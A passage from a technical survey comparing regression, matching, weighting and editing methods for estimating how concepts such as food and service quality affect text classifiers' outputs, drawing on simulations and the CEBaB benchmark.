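If we remove the ten reviews with good food and bad service, three cells remain, with means of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.95. We then have to estimate the score for the fourth cell without any reviews from it.

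| Method | Score for good food, bad service |
|---|---|
| Exact matching | none |
| Nearest match (good food, good service) | 0.95 |
| Regression additive in the score | 0.70 |
| Nearest match, corrected by that regression | 0.70 |
| Regression additive in the log-odds of the score | 0.70 |
| Regression additive in the logarithm of the score | 0.16 |
| Mean of the ten removed reviews | 0.40 |

All three regressions fit the remaining cell means perfectly, so we can't use the data to choose among them. Two of them agree on 0.70 only because 0.05 and 0.95 are equally far from one half. Both are wrong by 0.30, but an analyst who tried only those two might find their agreement reassuring.

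King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, call this model dependence, which they define as the difference between the predictions of two models that fit about equally well where data are plentiful. If neither model is steeper than L₁ and L₂ respectively, then approximately

```
|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × distance from x to the data
```

The proof follows each model from a point in the data, where the two agree, to the point x. Each model's prediction can change by at most its steepness times the distance, so the two predictions at x differ by at most the sum of these limits. This is only an upper bound, so models may still agree far from the data, as the two at 0.70 do, but the data don't guarantee it. Where the data contain many exact replicas of x, the analyst can average their outcomes without using a model.

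The bound is less reassuring for labels than for a continuous variable such as inflation, one of King and Zeng's examples. The possible disagreement is limited when inflation moves only slightly outside its observed range, but a label can't change slightly. The empty cell differs from its neighbours in just one label, and the predictions still range from 0.16 to 0.95.

Standard errors don't include this uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the form of the regression were correct. King and Zeng point out that searching for a better model doesn't help either without better data, better theory or a different question. A later reply to critics, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, favors checks based on distance from the data whenever the researcher isn't certain of the functional form. Researchers studying a classifier are almost never certain of it,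 since they would have little need of the regression if they knew how the classifier combined concepts. But better data are unusually easy to get for a classifier, because someone can write reviews for the empty cell and run the model on them.

When a text has no exact match, the analyst can drop it or relax the match. Gat and colleagues note that the set of exact matches can be empty, in which case their label-matching baseline gives no estimate. Dropping every text without a match leaves the 500 good-service reviews and a food effect of 0.65, which is correct for those reviews. The additive regression wrongly gives the same estimate for all reviews, where the effect is about 0.50. Relaxing the match puts the effect at 0.90 for bad-service reviews and 0.77 overall.

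### Matching first and regressing afterwards

Ho, Imai and colleagues (2007), in *Matching As Nonparametric Preprocessing for Reducing Model Dependence in Parametric Causal Inference*, note that estimates often vary a great deal with the choice of control variables and functional form, and that researchers usually pick the ones they publish from many trial runs that readers never see. They propose matching first, so that the groups being compared have similar covariates, and then fitting the parametric model.

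In the running example, with its ten rare reviews restored, the raw difference in means before matching is 0.79, the additive regression gives 0.63, the logistic one 0.61 and the saturated one 0.50. We then match every review to reviews with the other food value and the same service, reusing the ten as often as necessary. Good-food and bad-food reviews now have the same mix of service, and all four calculations give 0.50. The form of the regression no longer affects the estimated average effect, though an additive model would still give the same effect for both service groups.

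The matching method determines which effect the analyst estimates. If each good-food review is paired with one bad-food review and no review is used twice, the matched data contain 20 reviews with bad service and 500 with good service. The four calculations agree again, this time on 0.64, the effect among good-food reviews. Agreement between specifications is therefore not evidence that the estimate applies to the intended population.

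### Does approximating counterfactuals preserve the ranking?

Many users of explanations care more about how concepts rank than about the size of each effect. Gat and colleagues call a method order-faithful if, in expectation over datasets, it ranks any two concept changes in the same order as their true average effects. The ranking uses signed effects, so a change that lowers the score by 0.5 ranks below one that raises it by 0.1. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful and that "non-causal" methods can fail to be.

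The first half follows almost directly from the definition of an approximate counterfactual, which is a text whose score equals that of the true counterfactual plus an error with mean zero. Averaging over texts removes the error, so the estimated effects are unbiased and correctly ordered in expectation. The hard part, that a given match or edited text has a mean-zero error, is an assumption.

For the second half, they define a non-causal method as any function of the texts, the model's outputs and the labels of the one concept under study. They then construct a case that defeats it. Suppose the first concept change has a larger effect than the second, by an amount d. Add a hidden property that is present exactly when the first concept has its original value. A new model adds 2d to the score when the concept has that value and subtracts 2d when the hidden property is present. In the observed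 data the two always occur together and cancel, so every output stays the same and a non-causal method gives the same ranking as before. But changing the concept alone removes the bonus and leaves the penalty. The effect falls by 2d, which puts it below the other one. (The printed formula has the two signs the other way round, which would raise the effect by 2d. Swapping them repairs the proof.)

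Covariate-adjusted regression doesn't fit neatly into either category. It uses the labels of other concepts, which the definition of a non-causal method leaves out. However, that definition allows any function of the text, and a classifier can predict those labels from the text. Regression on predicted labels is therefore formally non-causal. So is matching on predicted labels, although Gat and colleagues count matches as approximate counterfactuals. A procedure can meet both definitions because "approximate counterfactual" describes how well a method works on particular data, whereas "non-causal" describes what information it uses.

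The proof of the first half requires only a predicted score with mean-zero error, whether or not that score came from a text. A regression produces such a score if it has the right form, labels for all confounders and sufficient overlap. It then preserves the ranking for the same reason matching does.

Neither matching nor regression can correct for the hidden property in the counterexample. The property completely determines the concept, so there is no overlap once it is taken into account. Real texts with the new concept value never have the property, so neither method can estimate what the model would do with a text that had both. Editing might work, because a real classifier reacts to the hidden property only if it leaves a trace in the text, and an editor who changes only the concept preserves that trace without knowing about it. For unobserved confounders, the important difference is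 therefore between methods that query the model on a changed version of the same text and methods that rely on its outputs for other texts. Editing still needs its own version of the assumption, because a language model that regularly makes reviews milder or longer when it changes the food introduces an error that doesn't average to zero.

Regression can also get the order wrong in another way. If we halve all the scores in the running example, the average food effect is 0.25 and the additive estimate is 0.31. If we then add a third concept, unrelated to the others, that always raises the score by 0.28, its effect is larger than that of food, but the additive regression ranks food first however many reviews there are. Exact matching ranks the two correctly in expectation, but not in every sample. If the estimated difference between the two effects has a standard error of 0.03, an unbiased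 method will still reverse them in about 16% of samples.

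## Simulations with known effects: wrong models, small samples and rare combinations

The errors described so far were derived from formulas and a four-cell table. Simulations extend the comparison to many covariates, flexible regressions and repeated samples. The experimenter decides how the output depends on the covariates and a treatment, which represents the concept. The estimators receive only each unit's output at one treatment value, along with its covariates and treatment, and the experimenter compares their estimates with the true effect.

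### Which learner is most accurate

Künzel and colleagues ran six simulations to find out when the S-, T- and X-learners do well. In each, they fitted the learners with random forests and with BART, a Bayesian sum of regression trees. They scored the estimated effects on 100,000 new units and averaged the scores over 30 repetitions.

| Design | Share treated | How outputs and effects arise | Smallest errors |
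|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Output depends on 20 covariates, effect is 0 or 8 depending on one of them | X-learner |
| 2 | 50% | Treated and untreated outputs follow unrelated linear functions | T- and X-learner, by little |
| 3 | 50% | Treated output is the negative of the untreated one, both curved | T- and X-learner |
| 4 and 5 | 50% | No effect, output linear or linear in pieces | S-learner |
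| 6 | 25% to 78%, depending on one covariate | No effect, output linear | S-learner |

When there is no effect, an S-learner that ignores the treatment gives the right answer, but any difference between the T-learner's two fits counts as an effect. BART did better than forests when a single linear pattern held everywhere, but worse when the pattern varied by region. Of 1,000 random tuning settings for the forests, none was best for both design 2 and design 4.

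Another simulation by Künzel and colleagues is closer to the case of annotated texts, which have a handful of labels instead of 20 continuous covariates. It is based on the voter-turnout experiment and has seven mostly discrete covariates. They treated the T-learner's estimates from the full data as the true effects, used them to fill in each person's missing outcome, and drew small samples in which one person in six had received the mailing. The X-learner was the most accurate and the T-learner the least, even though the T-learner's estimates had defined the true effects.

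Later comparisons haven't identified a single best estimator. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* uses the X- and R-learners as its baselines because they did well in earlier simulations. The DR- and R-learners did best in several of the studies that Okasa reviews. In one of these, by Knaus, Lechner and Strittmatter, no estimator was best throughout, but those that model both the outcome and the treatment performed more reliably across designs.

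### Two slightly wrong models

Modelling both can also backfire. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, estimated a population mean when about half of the outcomes are missing. An analyst who estimates the mean output with food set to good has the same problem, because the good-food output is missing for every review with another food value. They generated the data from four independent standard normal variables:

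```
y = 210 + 27.4 z₁ + 13.7 (z₂ + z₃ + z₄) + noise
log-odds of observing y = −z₁ + 0.5 z₂ − 0.25 z₃ − 0.1 z₄
```

The true mean is 210, and the observed outcomes average 200. The analyst sees only transformed versions of the four variables, such as exp(z₁/2), and fits a linear outcome model and a logistic propensity model to those. Both models are wrong but look plausible. In a typical sample, the linear regression explained 81% of the variance, and each model's predictions correlated at about 0.9 with those of the correct model.

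Kang and Schafer drew 1,000 samples of each size. With both models wrong, the results were:

| Estimator | Bias, n = 200 | Root-mean-square error, n = 200 | Bias, n = 1,000 | Root-mean-square error, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | −0.57 | 3.26 | −0.84 | 1.72 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 1.58 | 8.35 | 5.05 | 12.10 |
| AIPW | −5.12 | 12.96 | −21.03 | 157.21 |
| Regression fitted with inverse-propensity weights | −2.20 | 3.83 | −2.99 | 3.33 |
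| Regression with propensity groups as covariates | −1.27 | 3.51 | −1.49 | 2.10 |

The last three estimators are all doubly robust or nearly so, and all three did worse than regression alone. AIPW did worse even in typical samples. At n = 1,000 its median absolute error was 5.3, compared with 1.15 for regression. With a correct propensity model, AIPW had almost no bias, but its error was 1.75, no better than the 1.72 of the wrong regression alone.

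Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, replied that the example suited regression, whether by luck or by "cherry-picking". When they repeated the study, AIPW's error at n = 1,000 was about 84 instead of 157. Two runs of 1,000 samples can differ that much because a few very large weights dominate the result. In one of their samples, a unit with an observed outcome had an estimated propensity below 1/17,000. If the outcome had been binary and that unit's value had been 1, plain weighting would have estimated the mean at more than 17.

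Robins and colleagues then swapped which outcomes were observed and which were missing. Every doubly robust estimator they tried now had less bias and a smaller error than regression. They recommend estimators whose estimates always stay within the outcome's possible range. When the weights are highly variable, they advise analysts either to report how much the answer changes across models or not to estimate the population mean at all.

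In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) denied having picked the example for its result. They said they had designed it to resemble a study of dieting among adolescent girls and had expected double robustness to help. They explained that regression succeeded because its predictions were too low in the middle of the range and too high at both ends, and these errors cancelled.

Two other groups of discussants made regression fail by altering the design. Tan changed one covariate, after which the linear model explained about 99% of the variance in the observed outcomes but predicted badly where the propensity was low. Ridgeway and McCaffrey added an interaction that the linear model left out. In both cases Kang and Schafer used the observed data to find the fault in the model, then repaired it. In Tan's design, a plot of the residuals against the estimated propensities revealed the problem,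 and adding a flexible function of the propensity to the regression reduced the error at n = 1,000 to 1.27. In Ridgeway and McCaffrey's, the product term was highly significant in every sample they examined. After these repairs regression did about as well as the best doubly robust estimators. Kang and Schafer also liked a compromise suggested by Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) in *Comment*, which uses weighting for units with moderate propensities and regression predictions for units with small ones.

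So neither side defends AIPW with extreme weights or an unchecked regression. The case with the omitted interaction is the most relevant to concept effects, because when labels take only a few values, there is little else to get wrong about the form of the model. Labels also make the regression easier to check, because the analyst can average the residuals in each cell. In the running example, the mean residual of −0.27 for good food with bad service is more than five standard errors from zero if scores within a cell have a standard deviation of 0.15.

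### Where the data are thin

An interval around an estimated effect should be wider where the data provide little information about that effect. Künzel and colleagues tested this with the voter data by assigning everyone aged between 30 and 40 to the untreated group, which left no treated people of that age. They trained the learners on 50,000 people and computed bootstrap intervals by refitting each learner to resampled data. The intervals for that age group were narrower than for everyone else and contained the true effect far less often.

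The intervals were too narrow even with full overlap, and Künzel and colleagues suspect that the cause is bias, which resampling doesn't reveal. For the X-learner with forests, the bias exceeded 0.15 for more than 11% of people, although the average effect of the mailing was only 0.08. A narrow interval for a rare combination of concepts is therefore no evidence that the estimate is accurate.

Overlap can also hold in the population but fail in the sample. *Estimating Individual Treatment Effects using Non-Parametric Regression Models* (Caron, Baio and Manolopoulou, 2021) illustrates this with a single covariate x. The probability of treatment rises smoothly with x and never reaches 1, but at x = 2 only about one unit in 400 is untreated. A sample of ordinary size contains no untreated units there, so Caron and colleagues would restrict the analysis to values of x near zero, where both treated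 and untreated units occur.

Okasa found that cross-fitting helps only in large samples, using simulations that varied the treated share, the shape of the outcome functions and the sample size, up to 32,000 observations. Cross-fitting was always preferable to splitting the sample once, because it keeps the bias low and wastes less data. Some learners were unstable in small samples but the most accurate in large ones, so a ranking of learners from large samples may not apply to a few hundred texts.

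### Regression, weighting and matching on the same records

Estimators are best compared on the same data. Johansson (2024), in *IncomeSCM*, built a simulator from the Adult data set of 1994 US census records. It simulates people's age, education, occupation, family and income year by year. The task is to estimate how a year of full-time study, compared with no study, changes a person's income several years later. Johansson drew 50,000 records in which people chose their own studies. To find the true effects, he simulated another set of people twice, once with everyone studying and once with no one studying, which gave an average effect of about $40,900.

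The table gives the error in the average effect for two sets of covariates, either of which is enough to remove confounding. The last two columns use all covariates. They give the share of variance explained in observed incomes, under cross-validation, and in the effects, which vary from person to person.

| Estimator | Error, all covariates | Error, direct causes of studying only | Observed incomes explained | Varying effects explained |
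|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-learner, random forest | $487 | $1,143 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| S-learner, boosted trees | $533 | $1,528 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| T-learner, random forest | $2,719 | $10,931 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| T-learner, boosted trees | $207 | $16,549 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| R-learner type, boosted trees | $4,580 | $16,305 | 0.83 | −0.25 |
| Normalised weighting, logistic propensities | $4,878 | $3,369 | – | – |
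| Normalised weighting, forest propensities | $17,406 | $16,133 | – | – |
| Nearest-neighbour matching | $7,147 | $8,937 | – | – |

The S-learner estimated average effects well with both sets of covariates, but with a forest it captured almost none of the variation in effects between people. The T-learner captured more of that variation, but its average effect was much less stable. With boosted trees, its error rose from $207 to $16,549 when Johansson removed covariates that weren't needed to control confounding. Small differences in the table mean little, because each estimator was trained on only one sample and Johansson's intervals reflect only the choice of people in the test set.

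Weighting did badly, although the propensity models were extremely good at predicting who would study. For a randomly chosen student and non-student, they gave the student the higher propensity 98% of the time. A score this high makes weighting unreliable, because the two groups hardly overlap and the few exceptions carry huge weights. Without normalisation, weighting by the forest's propensities produced an error of $57,025, larger than the effect itself.

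The matching result is less informative about concept labels. Johansson matched on the Euclidean distance between many covariates, so most matches were inexact, whereas texts with a few labels often have exact matches.

The methods' ranking changed again when Johansson examined how the effect varies with education alone. The T-learner with a forest had best explained variation across all covariates, but here it scored −0.61, worse than assigning the average effect to every education level. The S-learner with boosted trees scored 0.33.

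### Does better prediction give better effect estimates?

Three of the regressions in Johansson's comparison each explained 84% of the variance in observed incomes, but their errors in the average effect ranged from $487 to $2,719, and their scores for varying effects from 0.03 to 0.30. The running example shows how this can happen. With a standard deviation of 0.15 within cells, the saturated model explains 85.7% of the variance in the 1,000 scores and the additive model 85.2%, but their estimates of the food effect are 0.50 and 0.63. The estimates differ because the ten reviews that the additive model predicts badly barely lower its accuracy but represent 500 reviews in the average effect.

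Tabular foundation models have greatly improved prediction. One of them, TabPFN, is a neural network pretrained on millions of simulated tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, it predicts the remaining rows without further training. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, used TabPFN and a similar model, Mitra, to estimate both the outcomes and the propensities in doubly robust estimators.

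Their first simulation adapts Kang and Schafer's design. The treatment raises the outcome by 6 for everyone. In the simple version the analyst gets the four original variables, and in the complex version only transformed ones. With 1,200 units, cross-fitting and the TMLE estimator, the bias as a percentage of the true effect and the coverage, meaning the share of nominal 95% intervals that contain the true effect, were:

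| Method for both models | Bias, simple | Coverage, simple | Bias, complex | Coverage, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic regression | 0.9% | 96% | 30.2% | 5% |
| Random forest | 8.6% | 84% | 18.9% | 47% |
| Ensemble of flexible methods | 1.2% | 95% | 12.2% | 69% |
| TabPFN | 0.9% | 98% | 6.0% | 93% |
| Mitra | 1.1% | 96% | 3.2% | 94% |

In the complex version, TabPFN's bias fell below 2% with 5,000 units, while the bias of the three ensembles that Weckstein and colleagues tested stayed at 8% to 10%. For the conventional methods, coverage tended to get worse as the sample grew, because their intervals shrank faster than their bias.

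The second simulation kept the real covariates of 4,802 mothers and children and generated treatments and outcomes in 44 ways, with 1,000 pairs per sample. With cross-fitting, TabPFN had the smallest average error in all 35 settings used for the average effect. Its average bias was 0.8%, about half that of the next best method. Plain g-computation with TabPFN's outcome model had a bias of about 1%, compared with 7% for weighting alone. It did as well as the doubly robust estimators, so adding propensities helped little when the outcome model was this good.

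In these simulations, better prediction gave better estimates of average effects, but only when prediction was measured on units the model hadn't seen. At n = 200, TabPFN nearly reproduced the treatment labels of the units it had been given. Its propensities separated treated from untreated units with a score of 0.95 to 0.97 on those units, but only 0.70 to 0.72 on others. Without cross-fitting, its intervals covered the true effect in 66% of samples even in the simple version, and cross-fitting raised this coverage by about 28 percentage points. Okasa's advice to use the full sample when data are scarce is therefore safe for an additive model with a few parameters, but not for a model that can memorise its input.

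A common check on propensities is whether weighting gives the treated and untreated groups the same average on each covariate, but this check did not detect the bad propensities. In the complex version, propensities from logistic regression passed it on the covariates that the analyst has, yet the groups still differed on the original variables and the estimate was badly biased. With labels, the corresponding mistake would be to compare the shares of good service, good ambiance and so on one label at a time. Those shares can match while the combinations of labels differ, so the comparison has to cover the combinations, or cells.

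### From simulated units to labelled texts

None of these simulations has a classifier's prediction as its outcome. *IncomeSCM* comes closest, because Johansson made the starting incomes by rescaling a random forest's predictions, but those incomes go through several years of simulated changes before the estimators use them. All the comparisons also use only two treatment values, so they don't test the contamination that a third value, such as "unknown", brings into an additive regression.

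Künzel and colleagues scored the learners against the mean effect among units with the same covariates, so their results don't show how accurate the learners would be for one particular review.

The worst failures are less likely with labels. If the analyst estimates propensities by counting, a concept value that occurs among n reviews with the same covariates has a propensity of at least 1/n. In a sample of 1,000, no review can then get a weight above 1,000, so a weight of 17,000 is impossible. A logistic propensity model that leaves out interactions has no such lower bound, and it can assign a tiny propensity to a combination that does occur.

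Small samples of labelled texts are a more common problem, as the running example shows. Suppose we draw many samples of 200 reviews in the same proportions, again with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each cell. The additive model's estimate of the food effect is off from the true 0.50 by about 0.13, and nearly all of this error is bias. The saturated model's estimate is off by about 0.06, but the model gives no estimate in the 13% of samples that have no review with good food and bad service. If an analyst uses the additive model only in those samples, the overall error is about 0.08.

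That favours the saturated model even with only two reviews expected in the rare cell, but the result depends on how strongly the concepts interact. In the example, the food effect is 0.30 larger under good service than under bad service. If the difference were less than about 0.12, the additive model would have the smaller error. With 200 reviews, the analyst could rarely tell which side of 0.12 the difference falls on.

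## Tests against counterfactual texts

Simulated units have known effects but no text, so researchers need pairs of texts that differ in one concept to score an estimator on a real text classifier. They query the classifier on both texts and take the difference in outputs as the reference effect. In CEBaB, people wrote the pairs by editing reviews, and the published scores include one for an S-learner. In LIBERTy, a language model wrote the pairs from a simulated causal process, and the published comparison includes no regression on concept labels.

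### CEBaB's reviews and edits

Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants. They asked crowdworkers to rewrite each review towards a goal, such as making the food sound bad or removing any judgement of the service, and leave everything else alone. The edits brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled the food, service, ambiance and noise in each text as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the editor's goal.

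Two texts form an edit pair if they come from the same original and their labels differ in only one concept. An estimator receives one text of the pair and the intended change. Its error is the distance between its estimate and the reference effect, averaged over all pairs. No estimator can reduce this error to zero, because two people who edit the same review towards the same goal write different texts. CEBaB contains 176 cases in which two people made the same intended edit to the same review, and in most of them the star ratings of the two resulting texts differ by at most one star.

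The explained models are BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are pretrained language models, and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. Abraham and colleagues trained each one on three versions of the rating prediction task, with five classes, three classes (negative, neutral and positive) or two. They used 1,755 training texts, one from each group of texts with a common original, so an explanation method fitted to these texts can't learn an effect by comparing two versions of the same review. The scores are averages over five training runs.

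### The S-learner and the matching baseline

The S-learner in CEBaB is a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from only the four concept labels, so it is additive in log-odds. For a test review, separate classifiers first predict the labels from the text.

Wu and colleagues reran this S-learner with the default logistic regression in scikit-learn, a Python library. The default includes a mild ridge penalty, whose weight is fixed at 1 while the information in the data grows with the number of texts. For a concept value that occurs in 100 texts and a class with probability 0.2, the information is about 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16, so the penalty shrinks the coefficient by roughly 1/17, or 6%. With only 20 such texts, it would shrink the coefficient by about a quarter.

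The regression's target is less clear. Wu and colleagues write the objective as a comparison with the classifier's full output, but scikit-learn's logistic regression accepts only class labels as targets. An analyst can work around this by entering each text once per class, weighted by that class's predicted probability. Fitting the regression to the most likely class is simpler, but it then estimates how often each class is the most likely one in a cell, instead of the class's mean probability. These two quantities are nearly equal when the classifier puts almost all the probability on one class for every text, but they can differ when it often splits the probability between three and four stars.

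The matching baseline draws one original review whose predicted labels match those the changed text should have. It uses the classifier's actual output for the test review, whereas the S-learner predicts that output too.

### The scores

For BERT, Abraham and colleagues report the following errors, where lower is better:

| Classes | L2, matching | L2, S-learner | Cosine, matching | Cosine, S-learner | Norm difference, matching | Norm difference, S-learner |
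|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Three | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Two | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The L2 errors for the other models follow a similar pattern. Each entry gives matching first and the S-learner second:

| Explained model | Five classes | Three classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.18 / 0.31 |
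| GPT-2 | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.52 | 0.19 / 0.31 |
| LSTM | 0.86 / 0.73 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.20 / 0.32 |

On L2, the S-learner does better than matching for every model when there are five classes, and worse for every model when there are two. On cosine distance, it does better for all four models with two classes, and equally well or slightly worse with five. Matching has the lower norm difference in every setting except GPT-2 with five and three classes, where the two methods are about equal.

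Abraham and colleagues conclude from the five-class BERT results that matching is the best method for estimating both the direction and the size of effects. That conclusion is generous to matching, since the S-learner has a lower L2 error than matching in the same results. Gat and colleagues cite the finding that matching beat all the other methods as their reason for leaving those methods, including the S-learner, out of their own comparison.

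The S-learner had a lower L2 error than the raw difference in mean outputs between texts with the two concept values, for all four models in all three tasks. For BERT with five classes, its error was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for the raw difference. With two classes, the errors were 0.31 and 0.51.

### Why the number of classes matters

Abraham and colleagues don't explain why the ranking changes with the number of classes. The change may come from the arithmetic of the distance measures, which could produce it even if the regression has the correct form, but nobody has tested this explanation on CEBaB.

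Consider a classifier that is certain about every text, so that its output is 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. Suppose the reviews in the changed cell are spread evenly over K classes. A random match from that cell is in the wrong class with probability 1 − 1/K, and its output is then √2 away from the right one. The cell mean is always √(1 − 1/K) away. The average distances for the missing output are therefore:

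| Classes | One match | Cell mean |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Three | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Five | 1.13 | 0.89 |

CEBaB's L2 score averages distances without squaring them, so with two classes, predicting the mean is no better than drawing one text at random. The advantage of the mean grows with the number of classes. With squared errors, the mean always does better.

The S-learner also replaces the known output for the original review with a prediction, which can increase the error when outputs are close to 0 or 1. Suppose a two-class classifier rates 10% of the reviews in the original cell as positive and 90% of those in the changed cell. A single match and a regression that predicts only the missing output both have an average L2 error of 0.25. A regression that predicts both outputs has an error of about 0.46, even if it gets both cell means exactly right, because it estimates a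 change of 0.8 for every review when the true change is nearly always 1 or 0. The published errors of 0.19 and 0.31 differ in the same direction. For a concept with hardly any influence, the ranking can reverse, because a match may differ from the original for unrelated reasons while the regression correctly predicts almost no change.

With five classes, the S-learner may gain more from averaging than it loses by ignoring the known output, while with two classes it only loses. Scoring an S-learner that subtracts the actual output would test this explanation directly and need no new data, but Abraham and colleagues report no such scores.

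A wrong functional form may still contribute. The regression has no interaction terms, and a complaint about the food may well affect a star-rating classifier's prediction more when everything else is good. But the scores alone can't distinguish this error from the others.

### What a low score means

TCAV, the method based on directions in a network's internal representation, matched some of the other methods' L2 scores without giving useful information about the direction of effects. Its cosine error for BERT was 1.00 in all three tasks, which is what random directions would give. Yet its L2 error with two classes was 0.31, the same as the S-learner's. With five classes it was 0.82, about the same as for one exact match, and for GPT-2 and the LSTM it was lower than for one exact match. A method can get such L2 errors by estimating effects close to zero, since its error is then roughly the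 average size of the true effects.

With two classes, cosine distance measures only whether the estimated effect has the right sign. It is 0 if the sign is right and 2 if it is wrong. For BERT, matching scored 0.75 and the S-learner 0.66, so matching got the sign wrong in about 38% of pairs and the S-learner in 33%. Most of these errors must involve tiny effects, because the norm difference equals the L2 distance unless the sign is wrong, and the two scores are nearly identical for both methods.

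Another result from Wu and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about cosine scores. As a baseline, they replaced the match with a randomly chosen training text, regardless of its labels. With five classes and BERT, the baseline's cosine error was 0.53, lower than for an exact match (0.60) or the S-learner (0.63). A likely reason is that the baseline subtracts the model's actual output for the review. If the true change moves a review from five stars to two and the random text has three, the estimate correctly takes probability away from five stars but adds it to three stars instead of two, which gives a cosine distance of 0.5. If an exact match also has five stars, the estimate is near zero and its direction is arbitrary.

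None of these scores measures the average concept effect. Abraham and colleagues define an error for average effects but don't evaluate any method with it. They report the reference values needed for such a test. Changing a concept from negative to positive raises BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars for food, 1.42 for service, 1.27 for ambiance and 0.75 for noise.

In another baseline, Wu and colleagues averaged the reference effects for each concept change over the human edits in the training data and used that average as the estimate for every test review. This is about as close to the true average effect as CEBaB allows, yet its L2 error for BERT was 0.80, compared with 0.82 for the confounded raw difference in means. For GPT-2, both errors were 0.68. Removing the confounding from an average effect therefore hardly changes the error on individual reviews, and an estimator could be excellent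 for average effects without ranking well on CEBaB.

The S-learner's 0.74 is better than this average because its effects, though additive in log-odds, differ between reviews in probability. An additive least-squares S-learner could do only about as well as the average.

### More training texts or more of each text

CEBaB's full training set has 11,728 texts, including all the edits of the training reviews. When Wu and colleagues added the human-written edits to the S-learner's training data, its L2 error for BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73, its cosine distance from 0.63 to 0.60, and its norm difference from 0.54 to 0.52. The errors for the other three explained models changed just as little.

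This result rules out sampling error, the penalty and confounding as explanations for most of the S-learner's error, which should otherwise have fallen much further. With more than six times as many texts, the coefficients have much less sampling error and the fixed penalty has much less influence. The edits also fill rare cells and weaken the correlations between concepts, because editors changed one concept at a time. More data can't remove the errors that come from leaving out interactions, replacing the known output with a prediction, or differences between texts with the same labels.

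Wu and colleagues compared the S-learner with causal proxy models, which read the whole text. A proxy starts as a copy of the explained model. In the simpler of their two versions, they append a special symbol to a review, meaning for example "set food to negative", and train the proxy to produce the output that the explained model gives for the edited review. They also train it to reproduce the explained model's ordinary outputs when the symbol is absent. To estimate an effect, they subtract the explained model's actual output from the proxy's prediction. For BERT with five classes, the L2 errors were:

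| Training data | S-learner | Proxy model |
|---|---|---|
| Single texts | 0.74 | – |
| Real reviews paired by their labels | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Reviews paired with human edits | 0.73 | 0.45 |

The middle row is the most informative about regression. Wu and colleagues formed its 74,574 pairs from the same 1,755 texts that the ordinary S-learner uses, matching each text with others that have the changed label and agree on the remaining concepts. Training on these pairs amounts to regressing the matches' outputs on the full text of the original. The improvement from 0.74 to 0.63 therefore required no new reviews or human editing.

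Besides reading the text, the proxy keeps the actual output and trains on pairs. Wu and colleagues removed the part of the training that uses pairs from their second version, which stores each concept in designated parts of the network. Its L2 error for BERT rose from 0.45 to 0.79, which shows that access to the text isn't enough to explain the whole improvement. They attribute the gains mainly to the training signal from pairs rather than to the additional data.

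The gap between 0.63 and 0.45 can be explained by how the texts were paired. A review paired by labels has a different author and wording, so the proxy can learn only how the output changes on average for texts like the original. A human edit keeps most of the wording, so the proxy can also learn how much of the original's residual variation remains after the change. An S-learner could use the same edits more efficiently, to estimate the correlation between the two texts' residuals. The experiment by Wu and colleagues used the edits only as additional rows in the regression, which lost the information about which texts belonged together.

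### Averaging several matches

Gat and colleagues tested whether matching improves when it uses the mean output of several matches. They explained five models with five classes: BERT, RoBERTa, the smaller DistilBERT, and two versions of the language model Llama 2 that they had not trained on the reviews. For BERT, the errors with one and ten matches were:

| Choice of matches | L2, one | L2, ten | Cosine, one | Cosine, ten | Norm difference, one | Norm difference, ten |
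|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text with the new concept value | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Same predicted labels | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Their trained encoder | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Averaging over ten random texts with the new concept value gave a lower L2 error than using one text that matched on every label, for all five models. A single match is apparently so noisy that averaging helps even when the covariates are wrong. Averaging helped less on norm difference, and for the trained encoder it made the BERT score slightly worse.

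Matching on labels with ten matches helps to locate the S-learner's error. It uses the same kind of information as the S-learner and also averages, but it keeps the actual output and needs no functional form. Its L2 error of 0.68 is below the S-learner's 0.74, and its norm difference of 0.43 is well below 0.54. Averaging the missing output left the norm difference almost unchanged, so averaging alone probably doesn't explain why the S-learner did badly on that measure. A more likely cause is that the S-learner replaces the actual output, perhaps along with its lack of interactions.

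The comparison is only approximate because the two experiments differ. Gat and colleagues weighted 24 concept changes equally, whereas Abraham and colleagues averaged the error over edit pairs, which are much more common for some changes than for others. Gat and colleagues also used half of their 1,463 training reviews as candidates for matching, or about nine per combination of labels, so many reviews can't have had ten exact matches. The score excludes reviews with no match, and so leaves out some of the rare combinations on which a regression would have to extrapolate.

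For DistilBERT and concept changes with more than 250 candidates, the trained encoder's error was lowest with about 20 matches. With about 100 matches, the error was as high as with a single match, because the additional texts were less and less similar to the original.

Edited texts had lower error than any matched texts. Gat and colleagues trained a small language model on human edits. For BERT, its L2 error was 0.42 with one generated text and 0.36 with the average of ten. The improvement from averaging suggests that part of the error comes from the wording of individual edits.

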